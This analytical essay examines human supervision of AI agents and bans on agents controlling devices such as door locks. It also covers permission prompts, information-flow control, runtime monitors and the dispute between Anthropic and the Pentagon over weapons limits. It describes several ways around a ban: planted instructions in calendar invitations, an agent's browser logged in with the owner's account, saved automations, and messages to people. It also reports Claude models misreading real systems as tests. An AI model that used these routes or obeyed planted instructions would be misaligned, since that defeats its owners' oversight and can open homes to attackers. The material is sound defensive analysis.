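An agent that needs approval waits however long the person takes to answer, but a supervised machine keeps moving while the supervisor notices the problem, decides what to do and presses the button. The distance it covers in that time is its speed multiplied by the supervisor's reaction time.

| Machine | Speed | Distance in 1 second | Distance in 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
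| Robot arm, slow | 250 mm per second | 25 cm | 1.25 m |
| Robot arm, faster | 1 m per second | 1 m | 5 m |
| Delivery robot at walking pace | 1.5 m per second | 1.5 m | 7.5 m |

The machine also needs some distance to brake. The slow speed in the table is the maximum that robot safety standards allow when someone is programming an arm by hand at close range. Even at that speed, a supervisor who reacts in one second can't stop the gripper before it reaches a hand 10 centimeters away. At a meter per second, a typical arm could finish most of its swing before anyone stopped it.

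One second is a good reaction time for someone who is alert, looking at the right machine and resting a finger on the button. Research on automated driving suggests that supervisors are often slower. In a simulator study published in 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take back control from an automated car. The median driver took about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 seconds if they had been reading, and the slowest took more than 20. These drivers had no urgent reason to hurry, but the car did alert them to take over, whereas the supervisor of a robot arm may get no warning.

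Attention also fades. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report the occasional double jump. Within the first half hour, they began to miss more of the jumps. Watching a reliable machine is a similar job, and it gets harder as the machine improves because errors become rarer.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software didn't correctly identify her or predict her path. The operator, whose job was to watch the road, had been looking at a phone and looked up about a second before the crash. Uber had previously cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

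When one person supervises several machines, each machine goes unwatched for longer. If someone watches three delivery robots on screens, looking at each for two seconds in turn, each robot travels six meters during the four seconds it is unwatched. With 50 robots, each goes unwatched for 98 seconds and travels 147 meters. In practice a company would have the robots request help, but safety would then depend on each robot detecting its own problems, and the supervisor would be back to approving requests.

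Factories partly address this problem with an enabling switch, which a person normally holds while programming a robot arm at close range. The arm stops if the person lets go or squeezes too hard, so a supervisor who faints or panics stops it without deciding to. But the switch doesn't detect whether the person is watching, and one person can't hold switches for 50 machines at once.

### Asking less often

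People who favor risk tiers can reply that these failures come from asking too often and about the wrong things. Someone who ignores the fiftieth prompt of the morning might read a prompt that appears once a day.

Anthropic's figures give this some support. Claude Code users reject only 3 percent of requests to run a command, but 39 percent of the plans Claude presents before it starts work. Users evidently do read the plans, but many rejections are probably about taste, such as preferring a different design, so they are better evidence of attention than of an ability to spot danger. Testers caught 17 percent of dangerous commands at the start of a session and 5 percent by the end, which is more direct evidence that asking less often would help. The benefit seems limited, though, because testers missed five in six even at the start.

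Research on searching for rare objects provides better evidence. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a little like screening luggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. If prompts work the same way, vendors should care less about the number of prompts than about the share worth refusing, and filtering out harmless requests would make people better at judging the rest.

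Vendors can already build such filters and use them to cut the number of prompts drastically. Cursor, which makes a programming tool with a similar automated reviewer, reports that only about 7 percent of chats that use it interrupt the user. The figure doesn't measure how well people answer the remaining prompts.

Google is removing some permission prompts by making the user's own action count as consent. From January 2027, Google will require apps for the newest version of Android to offer a location button when they need a precise location only once or occasionally. Apps that need only a few contacts will have to let the user pick them from a list. Users are less likely to press a location button by reflex than to approve a prompt that interrupts what they are doing.

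The oven knob that enables remote cooking works in much the same way, since turning it is part of getting the oven ready. The equivalent for a laboratory robot would be for a scientist to read the whole night's procedure, check the tubes, and start the run at the machine. The scientist would approve a single request, in the form that people seem to read most carefully, while able to see the equipment. This would not help with a spill at 2 a.m., which a sensor would have to detect.

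A request should also explain what led to it. If the owner's phone showed "Unlock the front door? This follows an email from an unknown sender", the owner could catch a hijacked agent much more easily. The lock can't add that explanation because it never receives the conversation. The model could, but an attacker controlling it would make it write something reassuring. The agent program would have to write the explanation from its own record of what the model had just read.

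## Does a ban hold when the agent has other tools?

A ban on controlling a device works only if the agent's commands pass through the software that enforces the ban. The same is true of a confirmation prompt sent to the owner's phone. Google's rule against unlocking doors blocks one way for an agent to unlock the front door, but an agent with enough other tools may have other ways to do it.

The argument against relying on such a ban has four steps:

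1. A ban on an interface forbids a route, such as an "unlock" call to one server.
2. The harm is an effect, such as a door that opens for a burglar.
3. Several routes may lead to the same effect.
4. The ban therefore prevents the harm only if every route passes a point that enforces it.

The claim that an agent has several routes to a device is the only step worth disputing. It is probably true for many of the agents people use, since a browser and a messaging app are among the most useful tools to connect, but it is false for an agent whose only tool is the home platform.

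### Four routes to one bolt

Suppose a household's agent can use the home platform, a web browser, automations that the householder saved earlier, and a messaging app. Each gives the agent a route to the door lock, though the messaging route depends on a person reading the message and opening the door. The platform's ban blocks only the route through the home platform.

A ban covers an effect only if every route to that effect passes through at least one point where someone enforces the ban. Enforcing it at the home platform isn't enough here, because some routes bypass the platform. Enforcing it at the model would cover every route, because they all start with text that the model writes. Enforcing it at the lock's controller would cover all electronic commands, though anyone with an ordinary key could still open the lock.

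| Route | Refusal trained into the model | Ban on the home platform | Lock that gives agents no unlocking key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | Usually works | Works | Works |
| Browser with the owner's login | Works if the model recognizes the aim | Doesn't apply | Fails, because the lock receives the owner's key |
| Saved automation that unlocks the door | Less reliable, because the request may name only a routine | Works if the platform checks what the automation does | Fails if the automation has its own key |
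| Message asking a person to open the door | Less reliable, because the request looks ordinary | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

The lock's credentials are the best of the three places to enforce a firm ban, but they need some preparation. Each caller must have its own digital key, so that the agent's key can lock the door and check the battery but not unlock the door. The household must keep the owner's login out of the agent's browser, and the platform must treat any automation the agent starts as the agent's own command. The lock would then reject the agent's attempts to unlock it by any electronic route in the table.

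A digital key can't stop an agent from messaging a neighbor to ask them to let the plumber in. The neighbor makes the final decision, so this is arguably closer to getting approval than to evading the ban. But the neighbor relies on what the agent writes, and a hijacked agent could write something false.

### When the model is the only guard

A refusal trained into the model covers all four routes in principle, but it is the easiest of the three to defeat. Schneier (2025) argues in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* that these systems can't separate trusted commands from untrusted data, so nobody can block planted instructions as a class. Even so, *Invitation Is All You Need!* estimated that the defenses Google added after the calendar attack on Gemini could reduce the risk to between very low and medium.

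The model must also recognize that the door is real. Developers often test agents on simulated devices, whose tool names and replies may match those of real ones. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) found that Claude models tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems around them were real. A model trained never to unlock a real door could therefore unlock one while describing it in its reasoning as part of a test. Developers can avoid depending on the model's judgment by giving the agents they test keys that work only on simulated locks.

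### The confused deputy

The saved automation is an example of a problem programmers have known about since the 1970s. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, which translated users' programs into machine code, could write debugging notes to any file the user named. Tymshare also wanted the compiler to collect statistics, so it let the compiler write files in the compiler's own directory.

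The billing records were in that directory too. A user who had learned the name of the billing file told the compiler to write the debugging notes to it. The operating system checked that the compiler was allowed to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy describes a compiler that had permission to change a billing file, though its user did not. The compiler had no way to indicate whether it was acting on its own authority or the user's. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy. A saved automation can be one too. It carries the householder's permission to unlock the door, so an agent that can start it can unlock the door without having been given that permission. The agent is also a confused deputy when it holds the owner's permissions and follows instructions in a stranger's calendar invitation.

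Tymshare tried a patch that let the compiler declare which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two. Each permission Tymshare added opened security holes in previously secure programs, and each restriction broke programs that people needed. The rule for opening a file eventually contained 14 "ands" and "ors". A home platform that keeps adding exceptions for carers, children and cleaners could easily run into the same problems.

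Hardy's remedy is a capability, a token that identifies a thing and authorizes its use. The user would hand the compiler a token for the output file, and a user without a token for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it. In the house, a request to turn on the hall light would carry a token for that light only, so an automation that received it could not control the door.

Hardy worked for a company that sold a system built on capabilities, but later theory gives the idea some support. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities differ fundamentally from ordinary access control and are not just another way to write down the same permissions. Capabilities still don't help if the agent has a token for the lock and an attacker persuades it to use the token at the wrong time.

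### Can a computer check every route?

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no program can determine, for every system, whether someone could ever obtain a particular right. A vendor therefore may not be able to list every permission in a house and have a program work out whether the agent could ever obtain the right to unlock the door.

The model represents a system as a table, with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might act on. The cells contain rights, such as "read" or "own". A fixed list of commands can change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or removes rows and columns. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that didn't have it.

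The proof shows that such a table can imitate any computer. It uses a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Harrison and colleagues represent each square of the tape by a row in the table, store the square's symbol as a right, and write commands that copy the machine's moves. One particular right then leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary machine will reach its final state. A general procedure for detecting leaks could tell us this, so it can't exist.

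This result doesn't rule out proving that a particular house is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare it to the grammar of programming languages, where no general test for ambiguity exists but people can prove that a given language is unambiguous.

Simpler systems do have a general procedure:

| Restriction on the system | Can a procedure find every leak? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Each command makes only one change | Yes, and fairly quickly for any one set of commands |
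| Commands can't create rows or columns | Yes, but it may take impractically long |
| Rights move only by a few fixed rules, as in the "take-grant" model | Yes, in time proportional to the size of the system |

The take-grant result also dates from 1976, according to *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, corrects a mistake, reprinted in several textbooks, in the original proof about commands that make one change, but the main result still holds.

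A house with a fixed set of tools, devices and accounts falls into the category where commands can't create anything. Checking whether a ban holds there is very slow in the worst case, but it should be manageable for a few dozen devices with simple permissions. It becomes much harder if the agent can create new automations, accounts, keys or helper agents, because each one adds a row to the table. A vendor that wants to be able to check its ban therefore has a good reason to keep agents from creating them.

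The check should also leave out people the household trusts. An owner can always give away a key, so including the owner would make every house look unsafe. The check should still include the agent, even if the household trusts it, because the purpose is to find out whether the agent can get around the ban.

### Tools that run other programs

A tool such as "run code" makes the problem harder. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) study an agent that repeatedly sends a program to a computer to run and reads the output. They call the agent unsafe if it ever sends a program that behaves exactly like a known dangerous one.

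No algorithm can predict for every agent whether a ban will hold. A finite blacklist fails because there are endless ways to write a program that does the same thing as a banned one. A list of approved tools also fails if it includes an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, because the interpreter can run a dangerous program it receives as input. Franco and Gershenson suggest that a chatbot that leads a person into a harmful act does something similar, with the person as the interpreter.

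Real agents have time limits and finite memory, so a tester could in principle run one until it stops or repeats itself. But in the worst case, a tester who can only observe the agent's choices must check every state it can reach. An agent whose memory holds just 10 entries, each with 10 possible values, could have about 10 billion states, and checking one a second would take more than 300 years. Reading the model's weights doesn't remove the difficulty in general, because computer scientists don't expect there to be a fast method for problems of this type.

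These results are about predicting what an agent will do, but blocking a command to a lock doesn't require prediction. The lock's controller accepts a short list of commands, so a filter can recognize "unlock" however complex the program that sent it. The theory therefore supports enforcing bans close to the actuator more than it supports abandoning them. It is a bigger problem for preventing harms that no single command causes, such as the toxic gas from two permitted chemicals.

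### Adding tools one at a time

People tend to check each tool as they add it. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that checking tools separately is not enough. Suppose one tool can read a door's PIN and another can enter it. Neither can open the door alone, so each passes its own review, but an agent with both can open it.

A diagram that links single tools to single results can't show what tools make possible in combination. Spera uses rules with several conditions, such as "PIN and keypad together open the door". To find everything an agent can reach, a program starts with the agent's tools, uses the rules to add whatever those tools make possible together, and repeats the process with the larger set until nothing new appears. This is fast even for large sets of tools.

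Such combinations seem to be common. Spera examined 900 recorded tasks from two public collections and found that 42.6 percent contained a step that needed several earlier capabilities at once. Spera works for a software company and has a provisional patent on the method, but acknowledges that security researchers have studied these combinations for decades.

The method can only use the rules it has. If nobody has noted that the owner's email sometimes contains a PIN, the program will report that an agent with email and a keypad is safe. The method is therefore more useful for a factory with documented equipment than for a home, where nobody keeps such records.

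In Spera's model, a new tool can only add to what an agent can reach, so an agent may become dangerous when it gains a tool that is harmless on its own. Similarly, the code of Hardy's compiler was correct when Tymshare's programmers wrote it but became unsafe when they added a permission. A vendor should therefore recheck the whole set of tools whenever the agent gains one, and approval for an agent with a calendar shouldn't carry over to an agent with a calendar and a browser.

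Separate agents can combine in the same way. Franco and Gershenson describe two agents that are harmless alone but cause harm when one acts on a number the other sends. If different companies run the two agents, each company's monitor has only part of the evidence. A household that connects both a phone assistant and an outside agent to its locks could face this risk without realizing it.

### Defenses and what they cost

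Developers can limit an agent's tools, narrow its credentials, track untrusted data, or check its actions with software outside the model. Many of the figures on the drawbacks of these methods come from AgentDojo, a test in which agents do office work, banking and travel booking while exposed to planted text meant to redirect them. None of its tasks involves moving a motor, so the figures are only a rough guide for physical devices.

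The simplest defense is to allow only listed tools. Google advises developers to give an agent no more tools and permissions than it needs, and to adjust them to each request. A household could follow this advice by running two agents that can't exchange messages, one that controls devices and another that has the browser and inbox. This would be less convenient, because the agent that reads the calendar couldn't warm the house before the owner gets home.

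Narrow credentials let an agent keep more of its tools. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, argues that permission to read a calendar should never also grant control of an actuator. Kolhe, who works on agent products at the identity-software company Okta, recommends credentials that name the person, the agent and the permitted action and, for physical equipment, expire within 5 to 60 minutes. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds limits on each tool's inputs and on which tool may follow which. A platform could use an ordering rule to refuse any lock command after the agent has read an email, but rules about pairs of tools would miss a dangerous combination of three tools in which every pair is harmless.

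*Bounded Agents* (2026) tested limits on delegated authority that were enforced outside the model. The limits reduced task success on AgentDojo by 8.6 percentage points. In 609 trials that simulated a completely hijacked model, 18 attacks (about 3%) still succeeded. That is a good result for email, but if the same rate applied to locks, an attacker who hijacked the agents in 100 homes would open about three doors.

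A more ambitious approach is to track untrusted data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft system that labels data by how secret and trustworthy it is, then uses fixed rules to decide where the data may go. The labels stay attached as the agent works, so a command based on a summary of a stranger's email is still marked as untrusted.

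*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each piece of data a list of the places it may reach. When an agent combines two pieces, the result may go only to places on both lists. Suppose the owner's spoken request may reach the screen, lights, heating and lock, while text from a calendar invitation may reach only the screen. A plan based on both can reach only the screen, which would stop an instruction hidden in the invitation from opening the door.

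Blocking calendar data from reaching the heating would stop the owner from having the heating come on when the last meeting ends. The household could allow meeting times through but not descriptions, though someone has to write each such exception and could make a mistake. Jiang and colleagues' system needs no changes to the agent or its tools, but it protects only data whose movements it can observe.

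CaMeL, another system that tracks where data came from, completes 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks, according to *ConfGuard* (2026). An agent without the protection would presumably fail some of the other 23 percent too. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that existing tracking methods slow agents considerably, a delay that matters more for a robot arm than for a thermostat.

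The remaining defense is a monitor that intercepts each action before it takes effect. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes one that works out what state the action would lead to, then allows the action or blocks it. How well a monitor works depends on what its rules require it to examine, as *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) explains. For a front door, the possibilities might be:

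| What the monitor must examine | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| The current command | Never unlock the front door |
| Earlier events | Unlock only if the request came from the owner's phone |
| Earlier events and their timing | Unlock only within two minutes of the owner's confirmation |
| The meaning of a text | Never ask a person to open the door for a stranger |

Ordinary code can apply the rules about commands, events and timing. The rule about meaning, which would cover the messaging route, needs a person or another model to interpret the text. That is slower, and the other model can make mistakes. *NOMOS* (2026) reports that in simulated airline customer service, using a model to check each change against the company's policy increased the average running time by 74 percent, while a check in fixed code took microseconds.

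Monitors don't always make agents less useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that small fixed checks could raise task success by blocking mistakes that would have ruined the task. *ConfGuard* adds a check for industrial equipment that compares the values an agent sends with a physical model of the machine. This check could catch an implausible pressure setting that data tracking would let through because it came from a trustworthy source.

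*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that checks everything that may have influenced an action. For example, it can block only those emails that go outside the company, contain secrets and depend on untrusted text. On AgentDojo, the monitor was about as secure as tracking data with labels and let agents complete substantially more tasks.

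A monitor can guarantee a ban only if every action reaches it before taking effect and the agent cannot change its rules. If the agent's browser can reach the lock maker's website, a monitor on the home platform will miss commands sent that way. A monitor built into the agent program could cover both the browser and the platform, but it would protect the door only from that agent.

### What a leaky ban still prevents

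Defenders of bans can reply that counting routes exaggerates the problem, because agents don't use all routes equally. An agent that has misunderstood its owner will probably send the direct command, which the ban blocks. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group of homes would have 100 wrongful unlockings a year without a ban, 80 from mistakes and 20 from attacks. If the ban stops all the mistakes but half the attacks succeed by another route, 10 wrongful unlockings remain, so closing one route of four has prevented 90 percent of the total.

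This depends on the mix of mistakes and attacks. With 20 mistakes and 80 attacks, the same ban would prevent only 60 percent of the total. It would also prevent fewer if agents that had made a mistake kept looking for another way to finish the task after the platform refused.

A ban can also make attacks harder to carry out. Google (2025) says its layers of defense against planted instructions push attackers toward methods that are "more easily identified" or take more resources. A ban covering the front door could plausibly have the same effect, because an attacker who uses the messaging route has to fool a person as well as the model.

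Violations may be easier to prove if the vendor defines the ban by the effect it prohibits. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* forbids people to use agents for actions that could compromise critical infrastructure, whichever tool the agent uses. It also forbids using stored credentials to get into another person's account without authorization. A vendor can close a customer's account under such a rule even if it didn't anticipate the method the agent used. If the rule mentioned only one interface, the customer could argue that it didn't cover the browser.

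Proving that an agent broke the ban still requires a record of who opened the door. If the agent uses the owner's login, the lock's log will probably list the owner. Separate keys for agents are therefore useful even where they don't block every way around the ban, because any opening with an agent's key is clearly a violation, and the household can cancel that key without changing its own.

The most serious problem with a ban that agents can get around is probably that it gives owners false confidence. An owner who reads that agents can't unlock doors may see no harm in leaving the agent's browser logged in to the lock maker's website. A platform should say that its ban covers only commands sent through the platform, and it should warn owners about saved logins. The platform can't check for those logins because the browser's connection to the lock maker doesn't pass through it.

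## Do bans survive customers who want exceptions? The case of weapons

A customer who dislikes a ban can ask the vendor to lift it instead of finding a technical way around it. Such requests have hardly tested Google's ban on unlocking doors, since no single household is worth much to Google. Most AI and robot companies ban weapons outright, and these bans are a better test because the customers who want exceptions include armies with large budgets.

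### What vendors forbid

Model vendors ban weapons in their usage policies. Boston Dynamics, Unitree and four other robot makers banned them in an open letter in October 2022.

| Vendor | What it rules out | Room for exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (November 2026) | Software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement"; putting weapons on drones or vehicles | Anthropic may agree different terms with governments |
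| OpenAI (October 2025 wording) | "Weapons development, procurement, or use" | OpenAI may approve national security uses |
| Six robot makers (2022) | Arming their general-purpose mobile robots, or helping others to do so | None stated, though they don't object to existing military technology |

Anthropic's ban covers both an agent that aims a gun and one that only writes the aiming program. The robot makers promised to review customers' plans "when possible" and to explore technical features to make their robots harder to arm. But a buyer with a drill can still bolt a rifle onto a robot. In May 2024, Chinese state television showed soldiers training with an armed robot dog that reporters identified as made by Unitree. The company said it didn't sell to the military. That may well be true, since the army could have bought the robot from a reseller.

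### Two bans that vendors dropped

OpenAI's policies banned "military and warfare" uses by name until January 2024, when the company deleted the phrase but kept a ban on developing or using weapons. It explained that some national security work fitted its mission. By December 2024, it was working with Anduril, a weapons company, on defenses against drones.

In 2018, Google promised not to build AI for weapons after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon project that used Google's AI to analyze drone footage. It dropped the promise in February 2025. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments protect national security.

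Both companies lifted their bans by editing a web page. They had an obvious commercial motive, but it is hard to prove that this was the reason, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had also changed many people's minds about whether arms work is wrong.

### Anthropic's exceptions for governments

Anthropic has kept its public ban on weapons, but a clause in its policy lets it "tailor use restrictions" to a government customer's mission and legal powers. Anthropic can do this only if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate, and no one outside the company has to agree.

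When Anthropic announced its first exceptions in June 2024, it allowed foreign intelligence analysis and said its restrictions on weapons and malicious cyber operations would remain. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in the dispute that followed, says that by January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon also permitted offensive cyber operations. Anthropic might not call an authorized military operation malicious, but the exceptions had apparently grown, and a reader of the public policy couldn't have known by how much.

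### The Pentagon's demand

In fall 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform. It told Anthropic to replace every usage restriction with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding.

The second limit is much narrower than Anthropic's public ban, which forbids any help with targeting. Under the limit, Claude could presumably propose targets as long as an officer approved each strike. Anthropic was therefore willing to give up most of the ban before the dispute became public.

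On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the Pentagon's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it. If Amodei refused, the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Judge Lin pointed out that the two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

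Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3. On March 4 Emil Michael, the official whose memo had called Anthropic hostile, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

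In his memo, Michael argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude mid-operation. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. Press reports linked the questioning to the January capture of Venezuela's president, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic didn't object to that use.

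### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon relied on two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts.

| | Older procurement law (section 3252) | 2018 supply chain law |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, September 25, by two votes to one |
| Main reasoning | The law is about sabotage by adversaries, and the government was punishing Anthropic for its criticism | The law covers anyone who may alter a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive |
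| Effect | Label struck down, along with the wider boycott | Label stays in force |

Judge Lin found that Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts and can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, so Michael's fear that Anthropic would switch Claude off mid-operation was unfounded. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with the next version. The appeals court accepted a form of this argument, because Anthropic shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon can't keep using old ones forever.

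The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, would have limited the law to deliberate subversion. At the hearing in May, she called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" (Bloomberg Government: *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat.

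On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, the company warned that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

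As of early December 2026, the Pentagon's label stands and Claude remains barred from its supply chain, but civilian agencies may use Claude. Contractors may use it in work unrelated to the Pentagon, as MeriTalk explained in April, when earlier rulings split the same way. In September, officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

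Anthropic has kept its two limits but lost the Pentagon as a customer. The main Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, which a company of Anthropic's size can afford to lose. But Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures against it would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", so keeping the limits could have cost at least ten times what the agreement was worth. Few vendors would keep their limits if they faced losses that large. Judge Lin's ruling removed the most expensive measure, the boycott by contractors, but other vendors have now seen that a refusal can bring this kind of punishment.

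The appeals court's reasoning could also apply beyond language models. If a supplier's motive doesn't matter, a robot maker whose software disables the robot when someone mounts a gun on it has arguably altered a product to deny its function. The robot makers promised in 2022 to explore such features.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon on February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. Under the terms set out in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", which is essentially what Anthropic had refused to accept.

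OpenAI says that directing autonomous weapons is one of its red lines, but its Pentagon contract bars the models from independently directing such weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and doesn't require a person to approve every strike. The clause may therefore add little to the Pentagon's own rules.

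OpenAI answers that the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so the Pentagon can't loosen the limit by rewriting them. But the published wording gives a date for only one weapons policy, the directive, and does so in a sentence about testing, so a government lawyer could argue that the clause on human control follows whatever policy is in force.

### Does it matter where the model runs?

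OpenAI relies more on controlling where its models run. The Pentagon reaches the models only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own filters and can update those filters. OpenAI doesn't put models on "edge devices" (computers aboard equipment such as a drone), and it argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on such a device.

Controlling a weapon from a distant server can be difficult because enemies jam radio links and each exchange takes time. A drone flying at 20 meters a second covers 40 meters during a two-second exchange. But some weapons can clearly tolerate a noticeable delay, since the US Air Force has for many years flown armed drones over satellite links from bases in Nevada.

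| Use | Contract term against autonomous weapons | Cloud-only deployment | Vendor's filters in the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model aboard a drone chooses targets | Forbids it but can't stop it | Stops it, unless someone copies the model | Don't apply, because the model isn't in the cloud |
| A cloud model sends targets to a drone | Forbids it but can't stop it | Doesn't stop it while the link works | May catch it, if the request reveals its purpose |
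| A drone runs a targeting program that a cloud model wrote | Depends on the wording | Doesn't stop it | May catch it while the model is writing the program |

The last case is realistic. QuEra's laser program, which Claude wrote, contains no language model, and a program that picks out vehicles in a video wouldn't need one either.

Cloud-only deployment keeps a model off a weapon more reliably than a contract term does, because the Pentagon can't install a model it doesn't have. OpenAI also has a chance to notice other violations because it runs the models itself. Anthropic had no such chance with the Pentagon, since Judge Lin found that its limits there were "purely contractual".

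But OpenAI could agree next year to put a model on a drone. That would be harder to reverse than a change to a usage rule, because OpenAI couldn't retrieve a copy that the Pentagon refused to return. Cloud-only deployment also offers no protection for models that anyone can download. OpenAI released two of these, called gpt-oss, in August 2025, and the smaller one runs on a good laptop.

OpenAI can change its filters while the Pentagon is using its models, a power Anthropic didn't have over Claude. That control makes OpenAI's barrier effective, but it is also close to what the Pentagon said it feared from Anthropic. Under the appeals court's reading of the 2018 law, the Pentagon could call the control a supply chain risk if it came to dislike how OpenAI used it. Judge Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

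### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses autonomous weapons but can't remove Amodei. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may turn down the military's business. In a statement from the institute, he objects to a company that becomes embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

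The Pentagon also worries that commanders would have to call Anthropic during an attack. Michael says the company's leaders told officials in December 2025 that they would have to call in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but an officer who had to call for an exception could feel that the company had such a role.

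One reply is that a supplier has a veto only if the military can't buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any vendor it likes, but ruled against the punishment. Thayer's point about embedded systems is still partly right, because moving the classified work was due to take about seven months. That is manageable for a planned change but very slow if a dispute starts during a war.

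Another reply is that "elected government" here mostly means the Pentagon. Hegseth can rewrite the Pentagon's directive on human judgment without a vote in Congress, so a promise to follow its policy constrains him less than a law would.

Anthropic's reasons for its two limits also deserve different weight. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run autonomous weapons. A vendor is in a good position to judge that, much as a crane's maker can refuse to approve a load whoever owns the crane. Anthropic objected to mass surveillance largely because existing law hadn't anticipated what AI makes possible. That is a political judgment, and the Pentagon's argument is much stronger against it. The reliability argument would no longer hold if a later Claude passed the tests, and Anthropic would then have to drop the limit on weapons or find another reason for it.

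### Voter targeting

Bans can also give way without a threat from a government. Anthropic used to forbid all political campaign material. In 2025 it narrowed the ban to deceptive or disruptive uses and to targeting voters. The November 2026 version of its policy replaces the general ban on targeting with bans on particular abuses, such as mass automated messages that hide their artificial origin, false information about voting, and deception meant to keep people from the polls. A campaign can now apparently use Claude to choose which households get an honest leaflet.

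The change doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic gave in to customers. The old rule would have stopped a school board candidate from using Claude to work out which streets to canvass, even though that harms nobody. But the new rules are harder to enforce because Anthropic must now judge whether messages mislead voters, rather than look for anyone sorting voters into groups.

Vendors of household devices may face similar requests. A landlord with 50,000 apartments might want agents to unlock doors for plumbers, and would be worth far more to Google than any one family. Going by Anthropic's dealings with the Pentagon, Google would probably write that landlord an exception and leave the public ban in place. Tenants would need to know about the exception, because they could no longer rely on the published rule.
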